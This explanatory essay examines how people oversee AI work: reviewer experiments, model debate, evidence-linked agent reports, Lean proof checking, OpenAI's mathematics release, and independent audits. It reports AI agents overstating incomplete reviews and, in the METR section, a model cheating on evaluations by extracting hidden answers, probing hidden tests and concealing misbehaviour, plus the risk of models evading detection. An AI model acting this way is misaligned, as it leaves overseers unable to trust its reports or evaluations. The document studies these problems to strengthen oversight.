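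People made very different mistakes in the three conditions, although their accuracy was similar. They accepted 71.5% of the answers with the full article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the explanation. These rates and the accuracy figures imply roughly the following results for every 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong.

| What the reviewer saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
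|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Model's explanation | 18 | 1 | 19 |

People who saw the explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with about 19% for people who saw the paragraphs. The paragraphs reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. The tradeoff was still a good one, because people who saw the paragraphs were about 4.4 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, while people who saw the explanation were only 1.6 times as likely. A colleague's approval therefore gives a manager much stronger evidence that an answer is right if the colleague read the source.

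The harm each mistake does also matters. A researcher who rejects a right answer may waste a few minutes looking it up again, while one who accepts a wrong answer may put it into a published dataset. If wrong answers were rare and harmless, the explanation could be the better choice because it is faster.

The explanations in this experiment were probably more misleading than some others would be. The researchers asked the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore expected an independent check but often read a one-sided defence. A model that checked the answers might have helped them more.

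Reading the explanations also increased participants' trust in the AI system that had produced the answers, even though they trusted the explanations no more than they trusted the paragraphs or the full article. An overseer could therefore be wary of an explanation and still think better of the work after reading it.

Three retrieved paragraphs can confirm that an article mentions a particular threat to an animal, but they may not show that an answer listing the threats omits one. Participants found it harder to check answers like this, which combined information from across an article. The full article led to the highest accuracy on these answers, although its advantage over the paragraphs was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

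### Whether people open the evidence

Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who did not appear to use the supporting information, so their results apply to reviewers who seemed to use it. In the earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one.

People looked at the evidence much more often in *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment by Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026). The researchers showed 208 people eight claims each, such as a claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its judgments were wrong. Participants could click to reveal the two documents on which the system had based its judgment, then chose to use the judgment or do more research.

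Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The documents appeared in the same window as the AI system's judgment, so participants could read them without leaving the page. The task may also have encouraged careful reading, because participants knew that their job was to evaluate the system and had up to five minutes for each claim.

Explanations made participants less likely to open every document. Of those who saw only the judgment and its certainty, 83% did so, compared with 57% of those who also read an explanation of the judgment and 55% of those who read an explanation of the system's uncertainty. But explanations did not significantly affect how often they used the system's judgments. Overall, participants used 73% of the right judgments and 36% of the wrong ones.

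This result suggests that explanations may do less harm when the evidence is beside them. It can't establish that the evidence was the reason, because Warren and colleagues gave every participant access to it. The participants' decision also differed from ordinary approval, because those who did not use a correct judgment were only asking for more research.

Participants complained that the documents did not name their sources. The researchers had removed the names so that people would not judge documents by their sources' reputations. Some participants tried to infer reliability from style, and several trusted documents more if they contained statistics. Overseers still need to know where a document came from.

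People may ignore evidence when they have to open another website to see it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions with help from a chatbot that answered half of them correctly. Participants could follow the chatbot's links, click a button to open a web search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Excluding AI tools, only 1% of those pages came from the chatbot's links. Because this is a share of pages, it doesn't show how many people checked an answer, but it does show that those who checked seldom used the chatbot's links.

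Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked depended mainly on their existing views, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer in front of them. This allocates effort poorly, because the answers that most need checking get no more attention than the rest. Warren and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted the system less tended to make more use of the evidence. A company that lets its managers decide when to check may therefore get thorough reviews from sceptical managers and very few from trusting ones, even if both supervise the same agent.

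### Changing how people review

Software can also have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other designs meant to stop people from quickly accepting the AI's answer. As a group, the designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

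Having people answer before they see an AI system's advice doesn't prevent overreliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), every participant did this, then could change their answer. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the right ones, compared with 40% otherwise.

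The researchers then tried to offset the effect of high trust with counter-explanations, which are reasons why the system's next answer might be wrong. The system added one or two whenever a participant's last rating was 9 or 10. At those moments, overreliance fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the system. The sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates also fell by 19% to 36%, so people did not simply become more reluctant to accept advice.

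Counter-explanations worked less well when the system always showed them. When the system was overconfident, participants with high trust who always saw counter-explanations did worse than those who never saw one. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may read such warnings less closely when they appear every time.

A forced pause had a similar benefit without adding information. When trust was high, participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could give a final answer. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy on the science questions, the only task on which the researchers tested it. When trust was low, showing participants a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help.

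These methods would be difficult to use on real work because the software needs an estimate of how much the reviewer trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour, but their estimates were not accurate enough to identify moments of very high or low trust. Their participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which gave them regular reasons to revise their trust, whereas the release manager may wait months to discover that a review was wrong.

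A company could more easily tell its reviewers to be sceptical. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction in four experiments with a total of 131 people. Participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI system. The advice became much less accurate partway through. Some participants read only neutral information about the system, while others were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice.

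The researchers measured performance with d′, a score of how well people separate two categories, where zero means guessing. Advice improved the average score by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the sceptical group. Wrong advice lowered the score by 0.68 in the neutral group and 0.64 in the sceptical group, but the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from zero. Correct advice helped the sceptical group slightly less than the neutral group, and this difference was clearer.

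The instruction therefore reduced overreliance slightly at most, and it increased underreliance. The abstract describes this as worse performance, while the discussion more cautiously describes no change with a slight tendency to worsen. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit. Peters and Scharlau compare the instruction to chatbot disclaimers, which often say that answers may be wrong. They cite one study in which a disclaimer had no effect and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance.

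General scepticism makes a person less willing to accept any advice, but doesn't help her tell good advice from bad. A counter-explanation gives her something specific to consider, and a pause gives her time to compare the advice with her own answer. If the manager had to decide first, she would have to review the files herself, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. But before reading the agent's report, she could still write down which files matter most and what would count as a complete review. None of these experiments tested that shortcut, but she would at least have a standard for judging the report that didn't come from the report itself.

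### Two models arguing before a judge

Counter-explanations come from the system whose answer is in question, whereas in a debate a second model argues against that answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They gave two copies of a language model a story and a question with two possible answers, and assigned one answer to each copy. The judge, either a person or a weaker model, chose an answer without access to the story.

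The debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked each quotation against the text and marked those that matched. The judge could therefore trust the wording of a marked quotation without trusting the debater. With debate, human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Judges were also more accurate with debate than when a single model argued for an answer that was as likely to be wrong as right.

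Checking a quotation against the story proves only that the words appear there. The quotation may come from a character who is lying, or leave out a following sentence that changes its meaning. An opponent who has read the story can point this out, which is the main reason to have two debaters instead of one.

The judges in this experiment also started with very little information, so some of the benefit came from seeing any part of the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks, with models as judges. Debate again beat advice from a single model that had to defend an assigned answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't, but the results were mixed when both had the same information. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial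 Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues found that debate improved people's judgments of disputed factual claims more than advice from a single model did. These included claims about COVID-19 on which people already held views.

Irons and colleagues cite related work on explanations that give the case both for and against a claim. Such explanations may reduce overreliance, but they don't eliminate it.

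Debate could help the release manager with the claim that is hardest to check, that there are no serious problems. She could ask a second model to argue that there is a serious problem and quote the lines that cause it, which would give her a specific place to look. If the model finds nothing, that is evidence for the claim only to the extent that the model usually finds faults when they exist, which she could measure by planting some. Both models can also overlook the same fault, especially if they are copies of each other.

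### A report with evidence for each claim

A work report can tie each claim about an agent's actions to evidence, much as verified quotations tie an argument to a text. According to Yang and colleagues, Hasan and Biswas had earlier recommended tying agents' status reports to records of the commands they ran, the changes they made to files and checks on the resulting state of the system.

Real evidence attached to a claim may not support it. In 56 of the 339 false or unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent cited a real edit or check as proof of a further result that it did not establish. One agent rebuilt a plugin, ran a start-up test that passed in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the host program should start normally. The test had used a simulated version of that program, and the real one hung when the user tried it.

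Yang and colleagues count evidence as support for a claim only if it matches the claim's object, conditions and state. In the plugin case, the test covered the right plugin but under the wrong conditions. In the "deployed and healthy" report described earlier, the evidence did not match the claimed state. A useful report should therefore include both the evidence and what each piece of it does not establish.

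The payments agent originally reported that it had finished the review and found no serious problems. Suppose that it opened 31 of the 40 files, as in the earlier example, and read 26 of them in full. With other details invented for illustration, its report could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence attached | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I opened 31 of the 40 files and read 26 in full | Lists taken from the execution record, with the nine unopened files first | Whether the agent understood what it read |
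| I changed nothing | A comparison of the project's files before and after the session | Changes outside the project |
| The refund tests pass | The command, its full output and the version of the code | The live connection to the bank, which the tests simulate |
| A refund cannot exceed the original payment | The two lines that enforce the limit, copied from the file | Whether another part of the program bypasses them |
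| I found no serious problems in the 26 files I read in full | A list of the kinds of fault the agent looked for | Other kinds of fault, and the remaining 14 files |
| I took "serious" to mean a fault that could lose money or expose card details | None, because this is an assumption | Whether the manager agrees |

The first row changes the manager's decision because it shows her that the review is incomplete. She can look at the names of the nine files and either open them or send the agent back. The fifth row gives less reassurance than the agent's original sentence, but it makes the limits of that reassurance clear. She can also choose files to spot-check from the list of 26.

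The software around the model should fill in the table's second column wherever it can. If the agent fills it in, the manager is still reading the agent's claims and may mistake them for evidence. The table has no green ticks for the same reason. In the experiments on displays, copied lines worked better than the agent's explanation of them, and a panel that opens beside the report worked better than a link to another site.

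The format combines features that researchers have mostly tested separately, on tasks quite unlike a security review. It could fail as the checklist did, by raising confidence without helping people catch more errors. A company could test this by mixing a few reports with known errors, in both the old format and the new one, into those its managers review. It could then compare how many errors the managers catch in each format, because their confidence would be a poor guide.

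### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish standards for how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. They should also be open about their confidence, capabilities and actions, particularly where a user might otherwise be surprised.

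Under that standard, the payments agent would have to mention the nine unopened files even if it never claimed to have read them.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Its standards for a conscientious professional include honesty about what the model did and did not do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made. Under the constitution, a model that declines part of a task should also say so instead of passing off a weaker result as its best work.

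The constitution goes further, asking Claude to be an AI system that people can rightly trust given the evidence they have, even though Claude may have evidence they lack. The passage is mainly about human oversight. Claude might be convinced, perhaps correctly, that evading its overseers would do good, but people who couldn't see its reasons would have no way to distinguish it from a dangerous system with the same conviction.

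The same idea applies to work reports. An agent that read all 40 files can't earn the manager's trust with a sentence that a careless agent would also write. She needs evidence that the careless agent could not provide, such as a record that the software around the model produced.

These documents set out what developers want from their models, but the models don't always comply. On OverclaimBench, every Claude and GPT model the researchers tested misled the reader in most of the reviews it left incomplete. The manager can still write the standards into the task by asking the agent for the names of any files it didn't open, the output of every test and a list of its assumptions. She can then see if one of these is missing, even if she doesn't know what the agent did.

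## Independent checks of claims about AI systems

The release manager can ask her agent which files it skipped, but she has no similar way to check any claim by its developer that the underlying model can prove new theorems or do original research. Checking this takes specialist knowledge, money or access that a customer lacks, so she has to rely on outsiders who have it. Outsiders have corrected several prominent claims, but their checks can also fail in ways that a reader of the result would not notice.

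### What a proof checker guarantees

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes 372 families of related results, including claimed solutions to many prominent open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of these came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

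In Lean, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the theorem's assumptions, earlier results and a few basic axioms, so persuasive writing can't get a bad step accepted. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", so a reader should check that the code contains no gaps and adds no axioms of its own. After that, the reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

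Such checks find errors that human referees miss. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. The company says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers in the process.

Lean checks the statement in the code, which may differ from the statement in the paper. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a line that looks just like the paper's can mean something else. Worse, if a definition's conditions contradict each other, nothing satisfies it, and any theorem about the objects it defines is trivially true. Running the proof again would not reveal either fault, so somebody who knows the subject has to read the definitions and the final statement and check that they express the claim.

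Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the formalised results. Checking it can take much less work than refereeing. One manuscript proves, in 199 pages, a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a rigged claim.

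Even if the theorem is true and the formal statement matches it, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) paired a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the expression equals 1, but the supposed factorisation equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean therefore confirmed the theorem but not the argument they had submitted.

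Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives, while the closest version in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Another bound differs in both its form and the argument behind it. They explain that a model can keep revising its code until Lean accepts it, and that Lean accepts a proof that repairs or replaces the original argument as readily as a faithful translation.

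They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That answer is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but not for one who wants to reuse an estimate from the paper, because Lean may never have checked that estimate.

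Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result concerns all possible texts, so an expert can still compare nine lines of code with one theorem.

Lean can't establish that a result is new, either. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The solutions may all have been correct, so a proof checker would not have exposed the false claim that they were new.

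### What readers found in the manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, and that the company revised 14 others.

Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI's internal audit found them, based on the company's own statement. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. The difference affects how far overseers can trust the company's own review. Fakti also reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results were published without full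 verification.

Specialists could have read only a few of the 722 papers in a day, so the three withdrawals don't establish an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

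A closer check of a smaller set found far more. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, but experts confirmed them. Without that confirmation, the result could have come from a checker that objects to every proof. The papers' main conclusions still held after revision.

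The same work describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed. OSVerify found a major error, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify then found another that invalidated the argument. Three reviews that find no errors may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one if the reviewing systems all come from the same developer.

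Some manuscripts are hard to check because experts can't follow them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. A Lean proof helps in such cases because it lets readers accept the theorem without understanding the paper.

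The manuscripts also support a claim about the model's ability, which needs a different check. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 372 families amount to about 9% of the problems. A proof can be valid regardless of how the model did on other problems, but nobody can judge the model's ability without knowing what it failed to solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish those problems too. Willison (2026) had raised the same point about an August release of ten results, for which OpenAI gave the cost of each success but not the number of failed attempts.

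OpenAI has since announced a result that outsiders can't check. On 26 October, it claimed that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the universe, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee releases the proof, the result is only a claim, regardless of the committee's standing.

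### Research graded by the people who had done it

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people who had already studied a question to grade an agent's attempt at it. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is receiving an unfamiliar kind of data.

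For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for experiments, and full web access. It couldn't look up the original findings because the researchers had not yet published them. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference submission.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular data paper |
|---|---|---|
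| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. An overseer who looked only at the execution record would have seen a lot of successful work.

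The reviewers rejected the papers because the agents had shown poor judgment. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen called it "a huge leap" for the other agent to conclude that no such signal could work after the few it tried had failed. Both found the writing impenetrable.

The logs show that the agents began with hypotheses much like the original authors', then dropped them after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

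These agents were fairly honest about their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. At the original deadline, the agents disclosed that their own automated reviewer had given a "Weak Reject". But they gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers and cited its approval in their final reports.

The automated reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it identified many of the faults that the experts later raised. Kirgis and colleagues do not call it accurate on this evidence, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. To measure its value, they would need to test it on good papers too.

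The human grading also has weaknesses. The expert reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, were co-authors of the evaluation, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Their criticisms overlapped with the automated reviewer's, however, which makes it less likely that they simply disliked a rival method. The grading covered only two papers, although a further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of the failures.

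Blind conference review would remove some of these biases but introduce others. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second attempt. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

### Scores that depend on the rules

Benchmark scores depend on judgments about what to count, even though they look more objective than a reviewer's opinion. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it submitted code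 designed to reveal the hidden tests.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable |

None of the three ways of handling cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removes most of the information about long tasks. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Any cheating METR failed to detect would inflate all three estimates. METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement, and an overseer who sees only one of them would not know how much it depends on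 the way cheating was handled.

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can all solve, depends on the software around the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working text. The foundation treats the first figure as the fair comparison with other models, but the second may be a better guide for a customer who will use the same features. A vendor that quotes 99.9% beside a competitor's score from the standard software is making a misleading comparison, even though both numbers are accurate.

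The test itself can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can repair real software, using automated tests to check each repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct repairs. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

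The audited problems weren't a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the percentages imply that at least about 82 of its 500 problems, or 16%, have faulty tests. Auditing problems that models fail is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lenient would more often appear among problems that models pass, which this audit didn't cover.

### An index rated by the company's own models

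In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, and the work Claude leads remains under human supervision.

An obvious worry is that Claude is too generous to itself. Suppose that Claude truly leads a share *t* of the work, and that the rating model correctly recognises a share *s* of those cases but wrongly credits Claude in a share *f* of the others. The index would then read:

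reported share = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

If the rater were wrong about 20% of the other cases, the index would have been about 20% in February even if Claude had led nothing. It was less than 1%, so *f* must have been about 1% or lower then. A constant error rate can therefore explain very little of the rise.

The rise could still be an error if the two months' ratings aren't comparable. Anthropic might have used a newer model for the later ratings, or Claude's accounts of its own work might have become more persuasive, if the rater relied on them. An outside auditor could test for this by having people rate 100 randomly chosen pieces of work from each month without knowing the date. If they credited Claude with 26 of the August sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 26% from 1%.

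The auditor would also need to examine what "leads" means. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents planned the experiments, ran them and wrote the papers, so a rater could reasonably say they led the research. But the research failed, so an index of who led the work doesn't measure its quality.

### What these cases imply for an audit

An audit should use tests the developer has not seen. First Proof, a mathematics challenge held in February 2026, kept its answers encrypted until AI developers had made their attempts. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the problems came from leading researchers who had solved them. Answers to a new test still need careful marking. Scientific American reported that experts began to question several solutions that had looked credible almost as soon as the answers became available.

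The auditor, not the developer, should choose which work to examine. About 216 of the 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof. Suppose an auditor picked 59 of those at random and had experts referee them. If 5% of the families without a Lean proof contained a fatal error, the earlier formula for spot checks gives the auditor at least a 95% chance of finding one. If OpenAI chose the 59 instead, the result would be weak evidence about the rest.

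Random selection is the right way to estimate an error rate, but an auditor may also want to limit the damage errors can do. In the October release, a claimed proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. Checking those two first would protect more of the later work than checking two papers that no other result depends on.

The auditor also needs the execution records. METR was able to give three estimates because it could see how GPT-5.6 Sol had passed the tests. With only a list of passes and failures, it would have had a single, much higher figure and no reason to doubt it. The records should include failed and abandoned attempts so that the auditor can rule out selective reporting.

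Finally, somebody should test whether the check itself is reliable. For a Lean proof, this means comparing the formal statement with the claim it is meant to express. For a benchmark, it means looking for tests that reject good work or accept bad work. For an automated judge, it means comparing its verdicts with those of experts on examples of both good and bad work, since its errors can include deferring to a false note.

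Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe one way to do the last of these. They interview experts about how they judge AI answers, turn the reasoning into written standards, and have a separate group of experts apply them. They then adjust an automated judge until it reproduces the experts' ratings. In a test of whether AI answers about the news were neutral, the experts' agreement was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against their consensus. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such evaluations, so their case for independent evaluation would benefit from review by people outside the company.

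Outsiders can't check hidden test questions for faults. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards and their validation method but keep the test questions private so that developers can't train for them. First Proof publishes the answers afterwards, which allows a fuller inspection but requires new problems each time. An auditor could also give the questions in confidence to a second auditor.

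### Who requires or promises audits

Developers have started to promise outside evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working within the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments are voluntary, and their value will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

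Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of AI developers. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to hold to account, but it doesn't give them access to a developer's systems.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss problems they could find with access to its internal workings, training methods and documentation. OpenAI gave METR more than question-and-answer access for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, including the model's raw reasoning, a version without some safeguards, and answers to a questionnaire about risks.

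GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR concluded that if a later model showed far less of this behaviour, testing before release couldn't establish whether it was better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR argues that telling the two apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Embedded evaluators could have such access, which is the strongest reason for the September pledges.

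### Objections about independence, secrecy and cost

An auditor with good access may have less freedom to publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR published its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same condition.

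Developers have a legitimate reason to protect technical details and security weaknesses. An agreement could let them remove such details from an auditor's report but guarantee the auditor's right to publish its conclusions and say what access it had. The auditor could also state how many passages the developer removed, so that readers know how much they are missing. Without that guaranteed right to publish, a favourable report is weaker evidence, because an unfavourable one might never have appeared.

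Experts can also advise a company on a release without endorsing its results. OpenAI sought advice on its October release from an independent group of mathematicians, but International Business Times Australia reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. When a company truthfully mentions such a group in an announcement, readers may assume that the group checked the work.

Cost is a more practical objection. Expert grading took enough time that Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, and few customers could pay for anything similar. But one published audit can serve every customer, so it may be worth its cost even if no single customer would pay for it. This favours shared funding or a legal requirement over leaving each buyer to arrange a check. Automation can reduce the cost, provided that experts still examine the parts a program can't check, such as the nine-line statement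 of a theorem.

An auditor paid by the AI developer it audits has a reason to please that developer. Evidence on this comes from environmental auditing rather than AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

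The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. AI audits are less standardised than measurements of chimney smoke, and few organisations can carry them out, which would make random assignment harder. It would be easier to arrange for a second team to rerun a random selection of the tests from the same execution records. The first auditor would know in advance that somebody might check its work.
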